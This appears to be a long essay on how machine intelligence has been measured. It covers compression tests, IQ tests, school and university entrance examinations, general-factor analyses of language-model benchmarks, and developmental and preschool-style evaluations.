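In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, tested language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They cut text, images and sound recordings into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed them using arithmetic coding with the models' predictions. DeepMind had trained the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, mainly on text. Chinchilla reduced the pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

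Chinchilla had to pick up the patterns of each image or recording from the piece it was compressing. That suggests it had learned something about finding patterns in general, as well as facts about English. It compressed the prize's Wikipedia file to 8.3% of the original size, but that result is harder to interpret because the model's training data included Wikipedia.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues dealt with contamination by collecting new text from the web, the code-sharing site GitHub and research papers. They measured how many bits per character each of about 30 public language models needed to compress this text, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas, so models that needed fewer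 bits almost always scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. For programming, the correlation was between −0.9 and −1 on every benchmark.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) disputes the straight line. It measured how well a range of open code models compressed unseen code from GitHub and how they scored on tasks in several programming languages. Each model first received light extra training in the format of the tasks, so that none would lose points for presentation. Scores followed the logarithm of bits per character. On such a curve, halving the bits from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the score as much as halving them from 0.4 to 0.2. A short stretch of the curve looks almost straight, which could explain the earlier result.

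The disagreement matters for forecasting scores, but both studies rank models in much the same way. A more basic limitation is that all of the models were neural networks trained to predict text, and more data and computing power usually improve both compression and benchmark scores in such models. The correlation therefore supports using compression to compare language models with one another, but it does not show that compression would correctly rank a language model against a robot or a program like fx2-cmix.

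Within that range, the measure is very useful because any newly written text can serve as test material, and nobody has to prepare an answer key. Developers routinely check a model's loss on text kept out of its training data, which is in effect Mahoney's test, although few of them think of it as a test of intelligence.

### Why the best models cannot win the prize

At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, or 140 times the size of the file that entrants have to compress. It compresses that file to about 28 million bytes fewer than fx2-cmix does. At that rate, it would have to compress around 5,000 files of the same size before the savings equaled the model's own size.

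Counting stored knowledge toward an entry's size is reasonable, but a billion bytes of text is too little for much of that knowledge to save more bytes than it takes up. A model small enough to be worth including knows very little. In March 2026 OpenAI held a contest for the best language model that fits into 16 million bytes and trains in ten minutes on eight GPUs. In a sample from *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, such a model continues a chocolate cake recipe by calling for "an infinite wooden cake".

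The method used in tufazip avoids storing the finished model, and in principle it would work for a model of any size. The remaining obstacles are the ban on GPUs and the 50-hour limit. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, defends the single-processor rule, arguing that it rewards better algorithms whatever hardware the industry favours. It may do so, and it keeps the contest open to people without a data centre. But general abilities emerged from prediction when developers used far more text and computation than the prize allows.

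### What text loss leaves out

A compression score is an average over all characters, and most characters have little to do with reasoning. Suppose a model compresses a 1,000-character worked solution to a mathematics problem to 800 bits. If the model considers all ten digits equally likely for the final digit, encoding that digit takes 3.3 bits. A model that has worked out the answer needs almost no bits for it, but its total is only 0.4% smaller. Slightly worse predictions of comma placement could cancel that gain.

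The score also rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If half the writers on a subject repeat a mistake, the best compressor gives the mistake a probability of one half. This suits a machine that has to imitate people, but not one that has to answer questions correctly.

Reinforcement learning makes text loss a less reliable measure of a model's usefulness, because it rewards the model for answers that pass a check rather than for predicting what human writers would write. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics or programming while its predictions of ordinary web pages stay the same or get worse. Huang and colleagues compared only pretrained models because a model is no longer a general-purpose compressor of text after further training. The correlation they found is therefore weak evidence about the systems that people now use.

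*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured only the bare model and proposes measuring a whole agent system in bits. However, an agent's mistakes can be permanent. A compressor that predicts a character badly uses a few extra bits and then continues from the correct text, but an agent that deletes the wrong file has to continue without it. If an agent makes an irreversible mistake in 1% of its steps, it will get through a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

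## IQ tests and school examinations for machines

A compression contest needs only a file of text. IQ tests and school examinations take far more work to write, but psychologists and teachers had already written them and tried them on millions of people. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed that much of AI research should consist of building machines that do well on established mental tests, an approach they called Psychometric AI.

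Bringsjord and Schimanski first defined an intelligent agent as one that excels at all established intelligence tests. Their final version adds tests of creativity and mechanical ability. In the Torrance test of creativity, for example, people list unusual uses for tin cans, and professional markers score the lists by fixed criteria. Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted this breadth because narrow tests were too easy to beat. Their own programs could already complete the patterns of shapes in Raven's matrices, including items that were new to the programs.

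Bringsjord and Schimanski were also building a robot, PERI, to work through the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale one subtest at a time. PERI had a mechanical arm and a camera, and it had mastered the subtest in which people arrange blocks to match a picture. It also solved a harder commercial block puzzle in seconds, which might take a clever person half an hour. Bringsjord and Schimanski were fairly confident that a machine able to pass established tests would also be able to do many other impressive things. PERI gave some reason to doubt this, because its skill came from an algorithm for block puzzles. For the next subtest, which involves putting pictures in order to tell a story, they had to turn to separate work on story generation.

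### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

In the same year, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a much simpler test-taker, an undergraduate project of about 960 lines of code. The program looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then tried a few rules. For number sequences, it checked whether the terms rose by a constant amount, grew by a constant ratio or followed some other common pattern. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It could find, for example, that "re" completes "wi.." and begins "..nt", giving "wire" and "rent".

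A person retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read. If the program couldn't handle a question at all, such as one with pictures, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing, which was a quarter of a mark when there were four options.

| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 (average 105.5) |
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
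| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program averaged 96 over all twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. This overstates its performance, because eight of the tests came from one author and used similar questions. If those eight count as a single test, the average falls to 83. The spread of scores is more informative than the average, with the best and worst results more than three standard deviations apart (45 points on the usual scale). The program did well on number patterns and logic, and badly on language and general knowledge.

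The program resembles the bundle of specialised algorithms that Legg and Hutter used to show how an IQ test could fail. Human tests rely on the assumption that no test-taker is built that way. This is a safe assumption for people and even for apes, but not for computers. Legg and Hutter argued that adding more kinds of test doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to decide which abilities to include, and the tests were supposed to determine that. Elsewhere they wrote that IQ scores are also hard to apply to machines, because a score compares a person with other people, whereas machines can differ from one another by orders of magnitude and the whole population changes as technology advances.

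Bringsjord and Schimanski could fairly reply that their definition required a machine to excel at all the tests, and the 2003 program did not. The program's results show that a good score on some IQ tests is not sufficient for intelligence. They do not refute the full definition, but that definition depends on a list of tests that has no natural end.

The same problem came up again in 2011, when the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged IBM's Watson to take a set of intelligence tests that he and his colleagues would put together. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, predicted that such a set would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The psychologists would choose questions that current machines failed and replace them whenever the machines caught up, so the tests would separate people from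 current machines without necessarily measuring intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also criticized their own work, reporting that the 2003 program could score slightly better than people on Hernández-Orallo's C-test.

### Machines as pupils

School offered a broader set of tasks that already ran from early childhood to adulthood. In the 2012 roadmap's reading scenario, a machine works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. Adams and colleagues pointed out that this is harder than it sounds, because picture books tell much of the story in the illustrations and the machine has to match the characters it sees with those in the text. Later it must read critically, looking for misinformation and judging the writer's purpose.

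The school scenario proposed by Adams and colleagues would place a virtual student in a real high-school classroom, where it would appear on a large screen. Software would turn speech and gestures into symbols so that the machine would not have to recognise them, and hidden staff could step in where the software failed. Adams and colleagues wanted to grade how the student learned as well as its answers. They also suggested surveying its classmates and measuring whether its presence helped or hindered their learning. Nobody appears to have run this test in full.

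They also recognised the danger of what they called a "big switch statement", a set of separate specialised programs with a simple controller that picks one for each task. To avoid this, they proposed choosing fairly broad tasks and using, say, an arbitrary textbook instead of one the developers knew in advance.

Ben Goertzel, one of the roadmap's contributors, proposed a more advanced version in 2012. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he would accept that a machine had artificial general intelligence (AGI) when a robot could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get its degree. Part of this is now within reach. A report by a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says AI can complete "almost" all written assignments for the university's undergraduates, according to Spitalniak's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report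 says* (2026). But a student who hands in good work at the end of a course has usually learned something from it, whereas a language model may have been able to do the work before term began. Completed assignments therefore don't satisfy Goertzel's important condition, that the robot take classes as people do.

### The Todai Robot

The most serious attempt to get a machine through an examination began in 2011, when Japan's National Institute of Informatics set out to get one admitted to the University of Tokyo (Todai). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two targets: a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own examination in 2021. The institute also hoped to bring together artificial intelligence research, which had split into specialities since the 1980s.

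Yusuke Miyao, who helped to direct the project, explained in History of Information's *Can an Artificial Intelligence Get into the University of Tokyo?* that the program would have to combine several AI technologies to read a question and choose an answer. In practice, different teams built separate programs for each subject. The mathematics program translated a question into formal logic and passed it to a solver. The history program searched textbooks and encyclopedias for statements that supported or contradicted each option. This was close to the big switch statement that the roadmap had warned about, although several of the programs were ambitious in themselves.

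In 2016 the robot scored 525 out of 950 in a mock version of the national test. Japanese schools convert such results to a standard score with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Glocal Khabar reports the robot's as 57.1, nearly the same as the year before. That was high enough for some well-known private universities but not for the University of Tokyo. But in a mock of Tokyo's mathematics paper, its standard score was 76.2, which would put it in the top 1% of candidates if scores were normally distributed.

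The team abandoned the attempt that November. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the researchers had found a limit in the program's ability to understand questions, and quoted the project's leader, Noriko Arai, as saying that AI has difficulty with questions that require a broad grasp of meaning. In *The Limits of AI*, Arai says the purpose had always been to find out what AI could not do, but the 2013 targets suggest that her colleagues also hoped to succeed.

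Arai was right about the program, but its limit came from the methods it used. By 2019 the institute and the telecommunications company NTT had turned to deep learning, and their system scored 185 out of 200 on that year's national English paper, according to Univ Journal. Its standard score was 64.1. Language models reached 90% on the Winograd schemas in the same year.

### ChatGPT sits the Tokyo examination

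The Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested OpenAI's models on Japanese entrance examinations every year since 2024. The overall score for the University of Tokyo combines the national test with the university's own papers. In 2026 LifePrompt gave the models images of the question papers, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a chain of cram schools, marked the written answers.

| System | Year | Examination | Result | Best human |
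|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todai Robot | 2016 | national test (mock) | 525 of 950 | – |
| ChatGPT | 2024 | national test | 66% | – |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | national test | 91% | – |
| ChatGPT | 2026 | national test | 97% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 2026 | Tokyo, science | 503 of 550 | 453 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Tokyo, science | 496 of 550 | 453 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 2026 | Tokyo, humanities | 452 of 550 | 434 |

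The national percentages come from bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* and Gemini's score from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that ChatGPT also beat the best human candidates for law and medicine at Kyoto University. In Tokyo's mathematics paper for science candidates, ChatGPT got all 120 marks. A year earlier it had got 38, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Kyodo News describes the 2025 model as the first to pass overall, but a company official quoted by Asia News Network puts it outside the passing range.

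The 2026 results cannot be explained by training on the exam questions themselves, because OpenAI released the model in December 2025, before the candidates sat the papers. But decades of past papers and sample answers are online, and a model can train on far more of them than any student could read. Satoshi Kurihara, head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that for this reason people and AI should not compete on the same field.

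An examination tests only a small part of what a university wants to know about a student, but it is useful because people who do well usually have other abilities too. Students have limited time and imperfect memories, so one who does well has probably learned quickly and can apply the same habits to a new subject. A developer can raise a model's score in other ways, such as by training it on more text or giving it more practice on similar problems. A high score then shows that the model can answer such questions, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will do on other tasks.

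In the Tokyo results, the ChatGPT model got full marks in mathematics and 90% in English, but only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. A person with the best total in the country would be very unlikely to do so badly in a subject they had prepared for. One cram school's marking of one model is not much data, but the Todai Robot had been just as uneven, with excellent mathematics and a moderate total.

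### The general factor in language models

Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904 to explain human test scores. In 2012 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted that machines had one. The factor is inferred from correlations across a population, and they could see no natural population of machines. A programmer could also write a machine that solved the hard questions in a test and failed the easy ones. Language models have since provided roughly the kind of population that was missing.

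The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a result of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average model. The next step is to find the weighted sum of these rescaled scores that varies most from model to model:

G(model) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

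Here the *z*s are a model's rescaled scores on *k* benchmarks and the *w*s are the weights, whose squares must add up to 1. If benchmarks rise and fall together, this one number captures most of the differences between models. When every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the share of the total variance that it captures is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance in scores if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 77% if each pair correlates at 0.71, and 100% if they correlate perfectly. Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis also treats part of each score as specific to its benchmark, but the two methods give similar results when correlations are high.

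Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on eight benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. Many scores were missing, so the main analysis covered the 19 models with scores on all five of the most widely reported benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component captured 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

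Some of this reflects progress, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, which still indicates a strong general factor. A permutation test, which compares the result with shuffled data, confirmed it.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he analysed each period separately. These figures use four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

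| Models released | Number of models | Share captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to developers first all taking the same approach, building larger models and training them on more text, and later specialising in reasoning, programming and tool use. The evidence for a fall is thin, because the 64% figure comes from four models, too few for a statistical test, and Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation could also produce a fall, because once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise and correlations weaken even if no developer has specialised.

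Krakauer also concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another, because seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are negative after he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24. Most of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so a model's five remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

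Finding a general factor in test scores does not show what causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that one can appear when different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, with no single capacity behind them all. Language models' benchmark scores can also rise together without a single underlying capacity. Developers train the models on much the same web text, and a model with more parameters and more data improves on most benchmarks at once. Developers also work to raise scores on the benchmarks that everyone reports.

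In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. It accounted for about 66% of the variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Krakauer reports that they considered "achievement" a better description than "intelligence". His own correction for release dates does not rule out scale as the cause, because two models released in the same month can differ a hundredfold in size.

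Scale and shared data are enough to explain the main facts, and they also limit how the factor can be used. It justifies ranking language models with a single score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but it would probably disappear if the comparison included machines built in other ways, such as the 2003 IQ program or the Todai Robot.

### Ten abilities instead of one score

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues returned to human psychology to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. They decided which abilities to include using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. The theory puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities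 and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
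| Total | 27 | 57 |

This improves on Psychometric AI because the abilities to test are chosen from a theory and the profile shows where a system is weak. GPT-5 got full marks in the subjects that schools examine most, but none for forming lasting memories. A school examination would hardly reveal that gap, since candidates do their learning beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that developers can hide the gap by letting a model reread a very long record of earlier work.

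The total is harder to defend because equal weights, though they reward breadth, would let a system reach 90 points without being able to retain anything new. The choice of abilities has a subtler weakness, because factor analysis of people finds the ways in which they differ. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had pointed out that ordinary IQ tests leave out important elements of intelligence that almost everyone shares. A machine may lack those elements.

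### Rating what a task demands

In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated the questions before they rated the models. They wrote 18 scales for features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and how unusual a question is. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and runs to 5 or more. They then used a language model to apply the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

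A model that can usually handle reasoning only up to level 3 will probably fail a question rated 4 for reasoning and 1 for scientific knowledge, however strong its scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues estimated a profile of abilities for each of 15 language models by finding the level on each scale at which its chance of success fell to one half. The method meets a requirement that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo set in 2012, that a question's difficulty should come from the question itself and not from how a particular population performs on it.

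The ratings showed that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. One set of civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required specialist knowledge and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The ratings could also be used to predict whether a model would answer an individual question correctly, and these predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure should be compared with the model's own success rate, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right 80% of the time. The method's advantage over other ways of predicting was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not used before, which is more impressive.

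An examination score predicts a person's results on new tasks reasonably well, but a machine's badly. So far, the scales have predicted results on new tasks for language models answering separate questions. Success in a job that takes a week also depends on whether the model detects its mistakes and recovers from them, and ratings of single questions provide little information about that.

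## Learning environments modelled on childhood

School examinations mostly test what a student has already learned. Supporters of a developmental approach wanted to start with a machine at a much earlier stage of development, place it among toys and teachers, and see whether it learned what small children learn there.

### From Turing's child machine to the AGI Preschool

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Turing proposed writing a simple program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult mind. He had already tried part of the idea on paper with his "P-type" machine, which starts with an incomplete program (Proudfoot, 2017). A teacher cancels tentative lines of the program with a "pain" signal and makes them permanent with a "pleasure" signal. This looks much like reinforcement learning. Turing found the results a little disappointing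 because the training had not been much like teaching a child.

Turing thought a child machine could learn without legs or eyes. He pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but got a good education once she and her teacher could communicate. Most later advocates of the approach gave their machines a robotic or simulated body.

In the early 2000s, an IBM group that included Sam Adams, later the first author of the 2012 roadmap, worked on Joshua Blue, a program meant to acquire common sense and something like emotions by exploring a simulated environment. The group's long-term goal was the toddler Turing test, in which a machine has to match a small child rather than an adult. They also wanted to use psychologists' tests, because these can show how a machine does a task as well as whether it succeeds. They don't appear to have published any toddler Turing test results.

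Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, described a more detailed environment for early-stage systems, loosely modelled on a real preschool. As Adams and colleagues later presented it, the preschool would have several learning centres:

- a table with blocks of different shapes and sizes
- a circle of chairs where people talk with the machine
- a collection of objects for practising visual and motor skills
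- a space for kicking and throwing balls
- a drama area where the machine watches and acts out movements and roles

Some of the suggested tasks measure learning directly. In one, the machine must learn to build a structure such as a pyramid from blocks. It should learn faster when a teacher also explains the task in words than from imitation and rewards alone. A machine that could already build pyramids would show no such difference. In another, the teacher moves a robot's body into a pose, and the robot has to stand up normally and then repeat the pose. A third tests whether the robot remembers events that brought it an unusually large or small reward better than it remembers other events.

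Nobody appears to have built the whole preschool and published scores from it. Bugaj and Goertzel discussed how to set it up in online virtual worlds. In *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI* (2023), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues returned to the idea with a successor to PERI, the robot that had arranged blocks for an IQ test. Other groups do not seem to have adopted either project as a benchmark.

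Adams and colleagues had identified one likely reason. Nearly every project that gave a machine a body did so in its own way, so other groups could rarely repeat the work. The main exception was RoboCup, a robot football contest in which some leagues supply identical robots and teams change only the software. But football is too narrow to test general intelligence.

### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and his eleven co-authors wanted a map that researchers with very different methods could share. They described a landscape that researchers could cross by different routes, unlike a typical technology roadmap, which shows one series of steps towards a goal. The landscape's scale was human development from birth to adulthood.

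One axis shows the four stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget proposed for a child's thinking. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age two, infants learn to move, grasp and search for hidden objects. In the preoperational stage, from two to six, they acquire language and mental images but cannot yet combine them consistently. In the concrete operational stage, which lasts until adolescence, children can reason about categories and numbers. In the formal operational stage, they can use deductive logic and reason about hypothetical events.

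The other axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from the people and culture around them. It starts with internalization, in which a child's speech gradually turns into silent thought. It then moves through the zone of proximal development, the things a child can do only with help, to "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as books and calculators. Adams and colleagues thought the two theories described the same process from different perspectives.

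They then placed seven test scenarios on this landscape, by their own count, but described only six under headings: unfamiliar video games, the preschool, the reading curriculum, stories and scenes, high school, and making coffee in a stranger's house. The seventh may be Nilsson's goal of automating paid work, which also appears on their map. In the stories and scenes scenario, a machine might watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or turn a written story into a sequence of images. Children could do the same tasks with the same material, so testers could compare machines and children directly.

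The group also listed 14 areas of competency, divided into about 70 smaller ones, to keep designers from choosing only tasks that suited their own environment. They presented the list as an intuitive aid and thought psychology could not yet supply a complete one.

A long list of tasks encourages developers to write a narrow program for each task and switch between them. This approach is called a "big switch statement", after a programming command that selects which piece of code to run. To guard against it, Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen closely related tasks in a preschool or other setting that the developer had not seen. They added that many of the competencies involve learning, so even a machine made of narrow programs would need parts that could learn a great deal.

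In language models, a single network instead learned to handle most of the tasks. The underlying worry still applies, because a network trained on hundreds of kinds of published task may do well on those and poorly on others. Testing in unseen settings is a sensible defence against this too.

### Counting competencies in 2026

Adams and colleagues offered a rough rule for judging progress. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas, in several of the scenarios, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they would be "almost there".

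The table applies this rule to the leading multimodal language models of late 2026, which accept images as well as text, assuming they can use software tools but have no robot body. The marks are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Area | Done well | Weak, missing or unclear | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | images, speech | touch, smell, taste | partly |
| Memory | facts, long documents | lasting memories of events | partly |
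| Attention | details in text | people and events nearby | partly |
| Social interaction | conversation, cooperation | long relationships | yes |
| Planning | long software tasks | physical plans | yes |
| Motivation | setting subgoals | emotional motives | partly |
| Actuation | – | movement, physical tools | no |
| Reasoning | mathematics, science | physical intuition | yes |
| Communication | language, diagrams | gestures | yes |
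| Learning | instructions, examples | keeping what was learned | partly |
| Emotion | recognising emotions | having and controlling them | partly |
| Modelling self and others | other people's beliefs | its own limits | partly |
| Building and creation | proofs, stories | physical construction | partly |
| Quantitative skills | arithmetic | counting objects in pictures | partly |

Four areas get a "yes", nine a "partly" and one a "no". If only a "yes" counts, the models have 4 of 14 areas, or 29%, which is interesting progress. If each "partly" counts as half, they have 61%, which is very substantial progress. If each "partly" counts in full, they have 93% and are almost there. The same models can reach any of the rule's three levels because the rule does not specify how to count partial success.

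The percentages also give every area the same weight and don't account for how tasks combine them. Suppose a task draws on four of the 14 areas, chosen at random, and a system fails if it lacks any of the four. A system that has mastered seven areas can handle only 35 of the 1,001 possible combinations, or 3.5%, although mastering seven counts as very substantial progress under the rule. A system that has mastered 13 areas can handle 71%.

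A year before the roadmap, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that general intelligence depends on "tricky cognitive synergy", in which the parts of a system achieve much more together than separately. A system with most of the parts might then do little better on a test than a narrow program written for that test. This fits the calculation above and is a good reason to doubt the rule, although Goertzel helped to write both papers. But language models became useful while completely lacking several competencies, which counts against a strong version of the theory.

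### Sam, Ben and the red ball

One preschool task tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The answer is the red box, because Sam did not see the move. Psychologists have used stories like this since the 1980s, and children usually start to answer correctly at about four or five.

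The roadmap's version of the false-belief test has a flaw that Winograd schemas were designed to rule out. A program can answer correctly by associating the red ball with the red box, without considering what Sam saw. Versions with neutral colours avoid this, but a language model can learn the usual pattern of false-belief stories because so many are in print.

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved around 90% of such tasks. Tomer Ullman of Harvard University then showed that small changes to the tasks could make the model fail. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". The model correctly said that somebody who had only read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, the model still said that the person would believe it held chocolate.

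Kosinski's published study, from 2024, used a much stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the person has a true belief, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored around 90% solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3.5's drop shows how much its first score had depended on the familiar pattern. GPT-4's result is harder to explain that way, since a model that always gave the usual answer would fail the true-belief stories.

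A model can correctly identify what someone knows and still fail to predict what they will do. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested models on everyday stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the person knew about the problem more than 95% of the time, but correctly predicted what the person would do next only about half the time. A child who understands that the shopper doesn't know about the mould would expect the shopper to buy the crisps. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how the ability developed than of its present level.

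### Whether abilities arrived in the human order

The child machine and the preschool are both based on the assumption that a machine should learn the basics of perception, movement and social life before it starts school. Adams and colleagues also used human development to arrange their scenarios, but they deliberately did not require machines to acquire competencies in any order, because researchers who worked with logic usually started with language and reasoning. That caution proved justified, since language models could discuss physics before they could process images.

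Researchers have since tested how far the order is reversed. For *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), Li, Gao and colleagues wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos to test 12 abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's stages. A question on object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, might show somebody hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them. They compared 230 models with adults recruited online, not with children. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

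| Ability | Stage assigned | Adults | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where objects end | sensorimotor | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Object permanence | sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Intuitive physics | concrete operational | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Seeing what others see | concrete operational | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Understanding intentions | formal operational | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | formal operational | 88 | 78 | 85 |
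| Using tools | formal operational | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do best on the abilities that people acquire last. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on these later abilities, but their advantage was smaller on most of the early ones, and they were worse at seeing things from another person's viewpoint.

The conclusion depends heavily on which abilities count as early. GPT-4o averages 71% on the five sensorimotor abilities and 87% on the three formal operational ones, which are tool use, understanding intentions and mechanical reasoning. But in Adams and colleagues' description of Piaget's first stage, infants already use objects as simple tools, and psychologists have found that infants expect people to act on goals. If tool use and intentions are moved to the first stage, GPT-4o's average there rises to 76%, compared with 78% for mechanical reasoning,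 the only ability left in the last stage. If the questions demand more than an infant could manage, as they may well do, they don't test an early ability.

The scores for individual abilities are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. A model that loses track of a ball among shuffled cups may have trouble following the video rather than lack an understanding that hidden objects still exist. Seven of the 30 models listed in detail score high on recognising what others can see and very low on understanding intentions, while the rest show the opposite pattern. A mix-up in the data could explain this.

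Li and colleagues also altered 45 questions so that the correct answer was reversed. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests they had relied on familiar patterns. Most models beat chance on both versions, but unlike people, hardly any did about equally well on both. Adding a short description of the concept to the prompt raised average accuracy by more than 6%, so some models may have had relevant knowledge they did not use.

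### BabyVision and its rapid rise

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 picture puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle, finding a matching shape or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%, and children took part in a smaller comparison. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults answered every block-counting question correctly, but no model got more than about a fifth of them right.

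Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 pupils from one school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four puzzles, so the ranking by age is rather rough. The full collection also includes mazes, paper folding and unfolded cubes, which are unsuitable for babies.

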